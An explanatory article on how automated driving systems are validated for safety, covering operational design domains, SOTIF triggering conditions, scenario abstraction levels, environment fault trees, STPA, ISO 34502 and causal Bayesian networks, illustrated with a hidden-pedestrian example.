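# Safety validation of automated driving systems: scenario testing, causal analysis and residual risk

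## What safety validation has to show, and why it is built on scenarios

Safety validation means showing that an automated driving system is safe enough to carry people without a human driver. Engineers do this with hazard analysis, simulation, track tests and records from the road, and regulators now ask to see the result. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It requires manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

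### The driving task and its limits

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineers' association, and known in the field as J3016. J3016 defines the driving task as what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what happens, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. The task does not include choosing the destination.

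The ADS works in stages. Sensing turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Errors in one stage affect the later ones. For example, if sensing leaves a pedestrian off the list, the plan won't include stopping for that person.

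SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5, and only Levels 3 to 5 count as an automated driving system (ADS). Up to Level 2, a human drives or supervises. At Level 3 the ADS performs the whole driving task, but a person must be ready to take over, and the system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over. If a part fails, or the vehicle is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, the ADS brings it to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition". In one J3016 example, a city-centre vehicle turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help. A Level 5 system would do all this on any road and in any weather that an ordinary driver could manage. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's cars,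 the familiar example of Level 4, to explain what Level 5 would add.

A system's level indicates who deals with a failure but not how often failures happen, so it is not a safety grade. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify the assignment. A Level 5 system remains Level 5 even if it encounters a road it cannot handle.

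For safety validation, the operational design domain (ODD) matters more than the level of automation. The ODD is the set of conditions the system is designed to drive in, such as types of road, speeds, weather, light, hours of the day, or a mapped area of a city. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because their ODD is a fixed course behind physical barriers. SAE International points out that a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build, despite its lower level. It is also harder to validate, because the ODD determines how many kinds of situation the safety evidence has to cover. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) observe that limiting the ODD is the most common way to keep that number down. But they know of no method for defining an ODD completely. After a crash, it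 may therefore be unclear whether the system failed inside its ODD or had already left it.

### What "safe enough" means

A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's behaviour, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, however rarely it occurs. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The International Organization for Standardization defines both terms in ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). The standard requires the absence of unreasonable risk, since no vehicle has zero risk. "Unreasonable" means "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".

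That is an ethical judgement, and engineers need something they can measure. Under ISO's approach, developers first set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre taken from traffic statistics. They then choose a validation target, an observable result from which they can argue that the system meets the criterion, such as a set number of hours in an endurance run without hazardous behaviour. ISO does not specify the numbers, so two manufacturers can follow the same standard and aim at different levels of safety.

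Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks the system against its specification. For example, if the specification requires the car to detect a stop sign at 80 metres, engineers test whether it does. Validation asks whether a car that meets its specification is safe enough on real roads. A car can pass every verification test and still be dangerous if nobody wrote a requirement for a situation in which it crashes.

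### Broken parts and insufficient functions

Car makers have long had a standard for functional safety, ISO 26262, which covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics or software malfunction. Its method starts from a list of malfunctions and the situations in which each would be dangerous. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) explains that experts then rate each combination by how often the situation occurs, how severe the harm could be, and how well the people involved could still control the outcome. Without a driver, much of that ability to control the outcome is lost.

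ISO 26262 also assumes that a vehicle is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why this assumption fails for automated driving. The road is an open environment where conditions vary almost endlessly, so the specification will have gaps. Some functions, especially those trained on data rather than programmed by hand, also have performance limits that no repair will remove.

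ISO 21448 covers this second source of danger under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It may be in the specification, for example if it omits an uncommon road sign, or in performance, for example if a sensor's range is too short. The standard excludes cyberattacks, which a separate standard covers.

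A functional insufficiency can be present in a car for years without effect, until a specific feature of a scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The circumstances that lead to the mistake are the triggering condition, the inaccurate classification is the insufficiency, and the needless braking is the hazardous behaviour. Whether anybody gets hurt depends on other factors, such as how closely the next car is following.

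A weakness in one component does not always lead to harm. Zhang and colleagues describe a sudden glare that makes a camera-based detector lose the vehicle ahead for a single frame. Tracking software, which carries objects forward from one frame to the next, will very likely fill the gap, and the car will drive on normally. If the tracking also has a weakness, the car may brake late, but late braking on an empty road harms nobody. A test of the detector alone would therefore record failures that the rest of the vehicle can compensate for, while a hundred uneventful drives through the same glare would not prove the detector sound. ISO calls weaknesses that are dangerous only in combination "multiple-point" functional insufficiencies, and engineers who test components one at a time will tend to miss them.

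### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts all possible scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. Area 1 contains the known scenarios that are not hazardous, Area 2 the known hazardous ones, Area 3 the unknown hazardous ones, and Area 4 the unknown ones that are not hazardous.

Much of SOTIF work consists of moving scenarios from one area to another. Analysis and testing move a scenario from Area 3 to Area 2. Engineers then improve the function, or restrict the ODD so that the car no longer meets the scenario, until the risk it poses is acceptable. ISO requires separate evaluations of the remaining risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The evaluations differ greatly because engineers can test a known scenario on a track, but they have no list of the unknown ones and cannot tell in advance whether an unexamined scenario belongs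 to Area 3 or Area 4.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways a scenario can be unknown. It can contain a factor that nobody listed, or it can combine listed factors in a way that nobody tried. A systematic search can find an untried combination, such as heavy rain, low sun and a car cutting in, but it cannot find a factor that is missing from the list.

### Scenarios in words, ranges and numbers

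Engineers choose test situations deliberately because driving until unknown dangers appear would take too long. *Scenario-based Verification and Validation of Automated Transportation Systems* (Neurohr and Möhlmann, 2022) reports that showing by distance alone that one system is safer than a human driver would take several hundred million kilometres, and that a modified system would need to drive the whole distance again. Engineers therefore test with scenarios. A scenario describes how a traffic situation unfolds over time, including the road, the weather, the road users and their actions. A scene is a single snapshot within a scenario.

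Menzel and colleagues noticed that different stages of development require incompatible kinds of scenario description. Experts in a hazard workshop need plain sentences, whereas a simulator needs an exact value for every parameter. Menzel and colleagues therefore proposed three levels of scenario, which most of the field has adopted. The figures below come from Neurohr and Möhlmann of the German Aerospace Center.

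| Level | The same scenario at each level |
|---|---|
| Functional (words) | A car in the right lane of a two-lane motorway approaches an obstacle and hits it. |
| Logical (ranges) | Each lane is 3 to 3.75 m wide. The car travels at 100 to 150 km/h. Car and obstacle are each 80 to 100 m along the road, with the car behind the obstacle. |
| Concrete (fixed values) | Both lanes are 3.75 m wide. The car travels at 125 km/h and is at 80 m. The obstacle is at 92 m. |

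A logical scenario can also include probability distributions, which record how often each value occurs in real traffic, and rules that tie parameters together. In this example, ten values for each of the five parameters make 100,000 combinations, of which 45,000 satisfy the rule that the car starts behind the obstacle. An engineer would learn very little from most of these. In the concrete case in the table, the car is travelling at 125 km/h and is 12 metres from the obstacle. If the obstacle is standing still, the car will hit it in about a third of a second, and no car could stop in that time. Menzel and colleagues turn a concrete scenario into a test by adding the behaviour expected of the vehicle and the equipment on which the test will run.

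Converting a scenario from words to numbers also loses information. Zhang and colleagues assume that a logical scenario always covers less than the functional scenario behind it, because nobody can list every relevant parameter. In the table, for example, "an obstacle" has become a position along the road, with no height, colour or lighting. If the real triggering condition is a dark object at dusk, none of the 45,000 combinations will contain it, so passing them all would not show that the car can handle it. Partly for this reason, Neurohr and Möhlmann add an intermediate "abstract" level, a formal, machine-readable description that fixes only the relations that matter and leaves everything else open.

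### The PEGASUS and VVM process

Two research projects with German government funding turned these ideas into a working process. PEGASUS covered motorway driving, and its successor, VVM (verification and validation methods), covered city traffic. Neurohr and Möhlmann outline a simplified version of the process that also draws on the European project ENABLE-S3.

Engineers first collect scenarios, some from experts and some from recorded traffic, and group them into classes. To describe them consistently, PEGASUS used a model with six layers: the road, traffic infrastructure such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, the environment, and digital information such as maps and radio messages. The engineers then set safety requirements for each class, stating what the vehicle must do in every scenario. Next they choose concrete values from the parameter ranges and run the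 tests, mostly in simulation but also on proving grounds and real roads. They evaluate the results, partly by statistical inference, and use them in a safety argument. This argument becomes part of the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The process depends on the choice of scenarios. Neurohr and Möhlmann give the example of following a yellow car and then a red car on a highway, where the second test adds almost nothing. Anyone who leaves it out is making a causal assumption that the colour of the car ahead does not affect what the ADS does. This is probably right for radar, but it should be checked for a camera facing a red evening sky. VVM made such reasoning explicit in its criticality analysis, a search for the phenomena that make traffic situations dangerous and the causal relations behind them. The aim is to reduce an endless variety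 of situations to a manageable, finite set of explanations. ISO 34502, a standard on scenario-based safety evaluation, includes an annex on the method (ISO, 2022).

Neurohr and Möhlmann do not present the resulting catalogue as complete. Roads and traffic keep changing, so they also want monitors that detect novel situations and identify scenarios missing from the catalogue.

### Causal scenario analysis and residual risk

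Criticality analysis is one form of causal scenario analysis, which means working out which conditions lead to a hazard, and by what causal path, and turning the result into test scenarios. There is no single standard procedure, so two teams that both report a causal analysis may have done quite different work, one with a whiteboard and the other with a database of recorded traffic. The methods include fault trees, which break a hazard down into the combinations of events that could produce it, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts look for control actions that would be unsafe and for the reasons a system might take them. *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) draws on studies of both. Causal Bayesian networks, a more mathematical method, are graphs of cause-and-effect arrows with probabilities attached.

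Some risk remains after the makers have applied all their safety measures, whatever method they use, and the decision to remove the driver depends on this residual risk. To estimate it for a known hazardous scenario, engineers need to know how often the scenario occurs within the ODD, how likely the ADS is to behave hazardously when it does, and how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be. They also have to allow for the unknown hazardous scenarios in Area 3. A passed track test provides evidence about how likely the ADS is to behave hazardously, but only for one set of parameter values. A fault tree may identify a dangerous combination of events without showing how often it occurs. Each kind of evidence, from an expert workshop to the investigation of a single crash, should be judged by how far it narrows the estimate of residual risk and which part of that estimate it does not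 address.

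## Expert analysis: working from a hazard to its causes and to test scenarios

An ADS can fail in ways that human drivers do not, so accident records from human driving reveal only some of the dangers. For example, Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues (2020), in *Identification and Quantification of Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving*, mention that reflections from a metal crash barrier could make a radar detect a nonexistent object, which has never caused a human driver to crash. Until an ADS has a long record of its own, engineers have to reason backwards from a hazard to its possible causes, then turn those causes into test scenarios.

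Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on a city street, and a driverless car fails to brake. Experts can analyse such a case in several ways, and they start by defining the hazard precisely.

### Deriving and rating the hazard

Analysts usually begin by listing ways the car could behave incorrectly. Many use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a technique from the chemical industry, in which they apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "too late" to a manoeuvre such as braking. In the pedestrian example, this gives no braking, weak braking and late braking.

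An alternative is to list everything that could go wrong inside the car and combine each malfunction with each traffic scene, but this soon produces too many scenarios to manage. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) reviews an earlier analysis of an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder. The analysts identified 37 malfunctions and 108 scenes, and generated more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios. Automatic filtering still left 750 for experts to read. Many of these were effectively the same, because different malfunctions can have the same effect. For example, poor lane detection, a wrong map position and a steering fault can all send a car into the oncoming lane.

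Graubohm and colleagues therefore leave malfunctions aside at this stage and consider only movements visible from outside the car. A car can fail to accelerate, slow down or change course when it should, or do one of these things when it should not. These six deviations cover all 37 malfunctions from the earlier analysis.

They tried the method on a scenario called "Occluded Pedestrian". A pedestrian emerges from a hidden spot on the far side of a two-lane city street and stops at the centre line. The car should slow down, move over within its lane and pass at low speed. Experts found that the car could endanger the pedestrian by not slowing down, by speeding up or by steering towards the person. It could also endanger its passengers by braking violently or by steering into something at the roadside.

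The experts in the 2020 paper considered a car that fails to move over, but listed no hazard for it. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2023) defines its hazard as coming closer to a pedestrian than an adequate minimum distance. A car that passes without moving over could well meet that definition. A small change of wording can therefore add a hazard to the list or remove one, and every later step relies on the list being correct. The 2020 paper warns that experts who examine scenarios by hand may misjudge or omit relevant hazards.

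Analysts then rate each hazard for severity (how bad the harm could be), exposure (how often the situation occurs) and controllability (how well a person could avoid the harm). ISO 26262 calls this step hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) explains the reasoning behind these ratings. The worse the possible injury, the rarer the accident has to be. Low exposure and good controllability make it rarer, and the design has to provide any further reduction needed. The standard grades this further reduction from A to D, with D the most demanding.

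For the hidden pedestrian, severity is high and the situation is common in cities. Controllability is close to zero, since the passengers are not driving and the pedestrian has a moment at most to jump back. In *Fault Tree-Based Derivation of Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, Schönemann, Winner and colleagues did such a rating for cars that park themselves in a garage and rated the goal of preventing collisions with people at C.

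Exposure is harder to rate for an ADS than for an ordinary car, because it depends on how the ADS drives. Warg and colleagues give the example of a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. This is dangerous with a human driver, who expects stronger brakes. An ADS that registers the fault can slow down and keep larger distances, so it will seldom need to brake harder than that. An exposure figure fixed before the driving style is designed therefore relies on assumptions about how the car will drive. Kramer and colleagues drop controllability from the rating and keep probability and severity, but they still need to know how often the car will meet the situation.

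### Fault trees with environmental conditions

Engineers often draw a fault tree to work out how a hazard could come about, since rating the hazard does not explain this. They write the hazard at the top and its immediate causes underneath, joined by an OR gate if any one cause is enough or an AND gate if all of them must be present. Then they break down each cause in the same way until they reach basic events that need no further explanation.

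Engineers originally used fault trees for parts that break. A camera dazzled by low sun is not broken, so a classical tree does not cover it. Kramer and colleagues added environmental conditions to the method and call the result an environment fault tree. It uses inhibit gates, which pass a weakness up the tree only if a stated condition holds, such as fog or glare.

Kramer and colleagues developed their method on a motorway system, but it transfers easily to the pedestrian. A simplified tree might grow like this:

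1. The top event is that the car does not brake for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.
2. An OR gate leads to three possible causes: the brakes do not carry out the command, the planner does not command braking, or the pedestrian is missing from the list of objects that the planner receives. Schönemann and colleagues use the same division into acting, planning and sensing.
3. Suppose the car has a camera and a lidar, and either is enough to put the pedestrian on the list. The missing pedestrian then leads to an AND gate, because both sensors must fail.
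4. The camera is weak against glare, behind an inhibit gate marked "low sun". The lidar is weak with surfaces that reflect little laser light, behind an inhibit gate marked "dark clothing".

At each step, the analysts ask whether the cause could be a random hardware fault, a mistake in the design, a mistake in the specification, or a bad input from an earlier stage. If it could be a bad input, they ask the same question about that earlier stage, and continue back until they reach the sensors and the outside world.

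The next step is to find the minimal cut sets, which are combinations of basic events that are sufficient for the top event but would not be if any event were removed. Low sun and dark clothing form one here, since neither is enough alone. To turn a cut set into a scenario, Kramer and colleagues keep only the environmental conditions and arrange them in time, because some must come before others. In this case, the scenario is a street with the sun low ahead and a pedestrian in dark clothes who steps out from behind a parked van.

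One scenario from their motorway study combines the weaknesses of three kinds of sensor. A car drives through fog, which impairs its lidar, and enters a tunnel, where poor light impairs its cameras. A much slower car then cuts in from the left, outside the view of the front radar.

### Attaching probabilities to the tree

Kramer and colleagues also use the tree to estimate how often the hazard will occur. Each environmental condition gets an exposure *e*, the probability of meeting it, and an error rate *μ*, the probability that the weakness leads to an error when the condition is present. If nobody knows the error rate, they set it to 1, the most pessimistic value. For a hazard H in a basic scenario Z, they calculate:

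P(H and Z) ≤ P(Z) × the sum, over all cut sets, of the product of *e* × *μ* for every condition in the set

The following example uses invented figures. Suppose the chance that a pedestrian steps out from behind a van is 0.05 per hour of driving. The sun is low in 5% of these cases, and the camera then misses the pedestrian 1% of the time. The pedestrian wears dark clothes in 20% of cases, and the lidar then fails to detect them 10% of the time. If this is the only cut set, the hazard's estimated rate is 0.05 × (0.05 × 0.01) × (0.2 × 0.1), or 5 in 10 million per hour.

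The calculation can also start from a permitted rate. If a regulator allowed at most 1 in 10 million per hour, the product of the two error rates would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. To meet that limit, engineers could improve either sensor, exclude low sun from the ODD, or make the car drive more slowly past parked vans. Kramer and colleagues warn that such changes may invalidate the earlier analysis, which the team must then repeat.

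Multiplying the figures is correct only if they are independent, and in this example they probably are not. In winter, the sun is low for much of the day and many people wear dark coats. In the worst case, everyone who steps out in low sun is wearing dark clothes, so the two conditions coincide in 5% of cases instead of 1%. The sensors may also fail together, for instance if road spray dirties both. If the lidar misses every pedestrian that the camera misses, the joint error rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. Together, these two dependencies would make the hazard fifty times as likely, so the supposed upper limit is far too low.

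Kramer and colleagues include a search for common causes, which helps with the ones analysts think of. Causal Bayesian networks, an alternative to fault trees, can represent a common cause such as the season directly. A second assumption, that the cut sets cover every way the hazard can arise in the scenario, is harder to fix. The formula gives an upper limit only if this assumption holds, and a cut set that nobody found counts as zero.

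### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Components that each work as their designers intended can still cause an accident by interacting badly. The method has four steps, which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises from the official handbook.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback comes back. In a car, the planner sends a path to the motion controller, which commands the brakes, while sensors report on the car and its surroundings. Third, the analysts identify when each command would be unsafe. There are four cases: the command is missing when the car needs it, given when it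 does harm, given too early or too late, or applied for too short or too long a time. Finally, they write "loss scenarios", which describe how each of these unsafe control actions could happen and lead to harm.

Graubohm and colleagues applied STPA in their 2023 paper to a hazard very close to the running example. They considered a car that does not brake to a standstill for a pedestrian in its lane and a car that leaves its lane towards a nearby pedestrian. They derived 14 unsafe control actions from these two kinds of behaviour, set aside two that involved human remote operators, and wrote 103 loss scenarios for the other 12.

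In one of the 103 scenarios, the motion controller gives no brake command because the car's estimate of its own movement is poor. An analyst who considers only whether the car can detect the pedestrian would miss that cause. In 48 scenarios, the causes were mainly failed control units or communication networks, which belong to functional safety. The team linked the remaining 55 to 18 triggering conditions, such as low sun or a wet road. A single condition could explain more than 40 scenarios, and a single scenario could have as many as 14 possible triggering conditions.

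In STPA, analysts list the hazards at the start and then use the method to find their causes, much as they would with a fault tree. Graubohm and colleagues criticise several publications for suggesting that STPA itself identifies the hazards. They also found the instructions for the fourth step too vague to produce a list of triggering conditions, so they added a fifth step for that purpose.

### From a loss scenario to a test

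Loss scenarios still have to be turned into tests. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) interviewed testing experts and identified pass and fail criteria as a main difficulty. Their paper, *The Science of Testing*, proposes "hazard based testing", which examines how a system may fail as well as whether it meets its requirements. *Systems Approach to Scenario Generation for Automated Driving System* (Khastgir, 2021) derives both the tests and the criteria from STPA, using a low-speed driverless shuttle as the example.

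One unsafe control action in that study is that the shuttle's path planner does not command braking when the shuttle is moving and there is an obstacle in front of it. Khastgir asks what data the planner would need to have for this to happen, which STPA calls the controller's "belief". In this case, the data show no obstacle in the shuttle's path because the obstacle detector has not reported one. The underlying cause might be that all the sensor feeds are late by the same amount, so they match and the software's consistency check finds nothing wrong.

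The parameters of the test come from this chain: the shuttle's speed, the position of the obstacle, the length of the delay, and which feeds it affects. The pass criteria are the belief and its reason turned into their opposites. *A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions*, a later paper on the same approach, divides such a test into six parts. For the hidden pedestrian, they could look like this:

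| Part of the test | Hidden-pedestrian example |
|---|---|
| Scenery | A city street with a parked van |
| Environment | Dry weather, daylight |
| Dynamic elements | The car, and a pedestrian who steps out |
| Additional context | The car is moving and the pedestrian is in its path |
| Stimulating point | Testers delay all sensor feeds by the same amount |
| Pass criteria | The detector reports the pedestrian, and the planner's data show the pedestrian in the car's path |

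The "stimulating point", an artificial delay, distinguishes this test from an ordinary pedestrian test. Without it, the car might pass a thousand runs while the weakness remained hidden. The two pass criteria help with diagnosis because they show where in the chain something went wrong. But they concern the car's internal data, and a car could meet both and still brake too late, so the test also needs a criterion for the outcome, with exact parameter values.

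For the shuttle, Khastgir derived 70 unsafe control actions, 250 parameters and more than 3,000 scenarios from 12 control actions. The number of scenarios depends on how finely the analysts divide the parameters, so a large number is not very impressive in itself.

### How ISO 34502 sorts the causes

Analysts must apply fault trees and STPA from scratch to each system, whereas ISO 34502, published in November 2022, offers a ready-made way to organise causes. Its annexes cover "traffic-related", "perception-related" and "vehicle control related" critical scenarios. Engineers often speak instead of three kinds of "disturbance", a term from the Japanese project that proposed the standard. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI, 2021) lists these as traffic, perception and vehicle stability disturbances.

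In the running example, the pedestrian's step into the road is a traffic disturbance. The sun shining into the camera and the van blocking its view are perception disturbances. A wet road is a vehicle control disturbance because it lengthens the braking distance. ISO calls the underlying method the "Physics principles scenario-based approach". Situations on the road are endless, but only a limited number of physical principles govern how light reaches a camera or a tyre grips the road, so a list organised by principles is more likely to cover the important disturbances.

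ISO 34502 does not cover the hidden pedestrian, however, because it applies to limited access highways, according to the scope clause published by BSI, the British standards body. It also excludes misuse, cybersecurity and the human-machine interface. A maker of city taxis can use the three categories but cannot cite the standard as covering its streets. The annexes on critical scenarios are informative, which in ISO's usage means they contain no requirements.

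In 2021, METI announced that the Japanese work would extend to urban roads. The *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*, from the Japanese car makers' association (JAMA), checks how well its traffic scenarios cover cyclists and pedestrians. The framework draws on data from Japan's institute for traffic accident research. These data can show whether the traffic scenarios leave out a common kind of accident, but they are much less informative about perception because they come mostly from human drivers, who do not use lidar.

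### What happened when people used these methods

*Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines HAZOP with STPA to analyze the WATonoBus. This slow shuttle runs on a ring road at the University of Waterloo in Canada, with a human on board for emergencies. The analysis identified 35 malfunctions and five main hazardous conditions at the level of the whole vehicle. The team used them to build test cases for the shuttle's actual planning software and ran these in simulation.

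At a T-junction, the team varied the number, type and position of other vehicles and the number of pedestrians, which gave 3,072 configurations. The software made some kind of error in 1,130 of them, more than a third. This is not a failure rate for the road, because the team chose configurations to challenge the software and nobody measured how often each occurs in traffic.

One of the errors was a deadlock in which the shuttle got stuck in the middle of the junction when other vehicles were in two particular positions. Simulation revealed this deadlock after STPA had missed it, although Sun and colleagues describe the discovery of "unknown unknowns" as a key advantage of STPA. The deadlock was a new combination of factors already on the list, and a systematic search can find unknowns of this kind.

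The lane-following tests showed that the shuttle would probably fail to slow down in time if an object appeared when the shuttle was about one second or less from hitting it. The researchers treat this as a boundary of the ODD. A pedestrian hidden by a van parked close to the lane can easily appear less than a second before impact, so the operator has reason to slow the shuttle down near parked vehicles.

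A case study of one method cannot show whether another would have found more. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared fault trees, STPA, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works upwards from the ways each component can fail. They divided 21 students into three groups and gave them three systems to analyse: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of approaching aircraft. Each group used each method once, on a different system. The researchers then counted the software safety requirements that the groups wrote.

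| Method | Average share of requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 0.23 | 0.30 | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.60 | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 0.44 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements and the widest range of types, but took the longest. The differences in output and time were statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of all existing items that a method finds. But the three unrounded averages sum to exactly one, which suggests that the column shows each method's share of the combined output. If so, a method could score higher by producing more text, even if it repeated what the others had found. None of the figures shows how many real dangers all three methods missed. The students also had little experience of safety analysis, and none of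 the systems was an ADS, so the experiment is weak evidence for preferring STPA in automated driving.

### Can such a list ever be complete?

The most common objection to expert analysis is that nobody can prove that the list of hazards and causes is complete, and proponents largely concede this. Graubohm and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that analysts who forget one kind of hazardous behaviour will also miss every unsafe control action and triggering condition that belongs to it. They regard it as an open question how to check the thoroughness of an STPA. Kramer and colleagues expect to find out only later how well their method finds hazards, for example by comparing hazard rates in real traffic.

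DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022), a method paper from the French transport ministry, recommends combining deductive analysis, which works from a danger to its causes, with inductive analysis, which works from component failures to the dangers they create. One may find a cause that the other misses. The paper also recommends including every scenario the experts generate in the later risk calculation, even if someone then marks it as implausible, which prevents anyone from dropping an inconvenient scenario without leaving a record. Adding inductive analysis has limits, however. Graubohm and colleagues observe that an inductive analysis of triggering conditions starts from known conditions, so it does little to find new ones.

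Another reply is that the law does not require completeness. The European regulation on automated driving, which DGITM quotes, requires scenarios that cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations". An expert analysis can meet that standard because it documents what competent people could foresee and how they looked for it. It provides no evidence on whether the combined risk from the remaining unforeseen situations is acceptable.

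Critics also complain that the results depend on who does the analysis. Graubohm and colleagues report the view of Zhu and colleagues that STPA gives so little guidance that it turns into haphazard brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues agree that the guidance is thin, but argue that going through each unsafe control action in turn is more systematic than collecting ideas and depends less on any one person's experience. This is plausible, but it rests on their own impression of one analysis. A proper test would have several teams apply the same method to the same vehicle and compare their lists. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment was not such a test, because only one group applied each method to each system.

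Warg and colleagues, who include engineers from companies developing automated driving, go further and call listing operational situations in a HARA "both intractable and unnecessary". The number of situations is practically infinite, and they argue that safety goals can refer to outcomes instead. They would first set a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths, then divide all possible incidents into types, such as collisions with a pedestrian at under 10 km/h and at 10 to 70 km/h. Each type gets its own maximum frequency, and the combined contribution of all types to each class of consequence must stay below that class's limit. The list of types can be complete by definition because it can cover every possible collision, whatever the cause.

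This makes the set of goals complete, but engineers could still overlook ways the car might fail to meet them. They cannot tell from a limit on collisions with pedestrians that low sun and dark clothing together might stop both sensors from detecting someone. Warg and colleagues accept this, and expect scenario analysis to remain an important tool at the design stage. Under their approach, the maker must also show that the car stays below each limit. Test driving alone cannot show this for rare collisions, so the maker still needs scenarios and some reason to believe they include the important ones.

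## Causal models: separating causes from correlations

The fault-tree estimate for the hidden pedestrian came out too low because winter brings both low sun and dark coats. Recorded data can mislead engineers in a similar way. Suppose a camera misses more pedestrians when the road is wet. The cause may be the water, which reflects headlights, or the dim light that comes with rain. Engineers need to know which it is to improve the camera.

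With a causal model, engineers can estimate what would happen if they changed something, even if all their data come from watching traffic. Most of this work in automated driving follows computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory.

### Observing a value and setting it

In Pearl's graphs, each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first variable may directly influence the second. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* that a missing arrow is a stronger claim than a drawn one, because it rules out a direct influence that an arrow would only allow for. In a causal Bayesian network, every node also has a table with the probability of each of its values, given the values of its direct causes.

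P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X happened to have the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if somebody set X to x from outside and left everything else alone. Setting X means deleting the arrows that lead into it on the graph, since its usual causes no longer determine its value.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) begins with a graph of two nodes: an object's luminance (its light intensity) and whether a camera detects the object. The camera misses dark objects more often, and an object it missed is more likely to have been dark. Observing either variable therefore gives information about the other, but intervening works only from luminance to detection. Adding light changes what the camera detects, whereas overwriting the detector's output would not change the object's luminance.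 Data on these two variables alone are not enough to determine the direction of the arrow between them, so someone who knows how cameras work has to specify it.

Pearl also distinguishes counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. An example is whether the camera would have detected a particular pedestrian if the image had been darker.

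### A camera in bright light

Gansch and colleagues then add the weather, which influences both luminance and detection. Such a common cause is called a confounder. The table gives the results calculated from probabilities they chose for illustration.

| Luminance | Objects missed when luminance is observed at this level | Objects missed when luminance is set to this level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.75% |
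| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.8% | 5.85% |

The camera misses 5.5% of objects overall. When luminance is set by intervention, the camera performs worst at the highest of the three levels, even though it appears to perform better in brighter conditions in the observed data.

The calculation for high luminance explains the reversal. At that level, the camera misses 4% of objects in sun, 8% in rain and 10.5% in snow. The weather overall is sunny 60% of the time, rainy 30% and snowy 10%, but high-luminance cases are 82.5% sunny, 15% rainy and 2.5% snowy. Averaging the three miss rates with the high-luminance weights gives the observed 4.8%. Setting the luminance to high does not change the weather, so the overall weights of 60, 30 and 10% apply, giving a miss rate of 5.85%.

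Medium luminance is better than high luminance in every kind of weather: 3.5% against 4% in sun, 7% against 8% in rain, and 9% against 10.5% in snow. High luminance looks better in the combined data only because it is more common in good weather. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

Gansch and colleagues use the example to design a safety measure that adjusts the brightness of each image before the software looks for objects. If an engineer relies on the correlation and makes images brighter, the share of objects missed rises from 5.5% to 5.66%. If the engineer instead uses the causal result and moves images towards medium brightness, which includes darkening 40% of the brightest ones, the share falls to 5.39%. The data are made up, so the sizes of these changes mean little, but the example shows that a safety measure based on a correlation can make detection worse.

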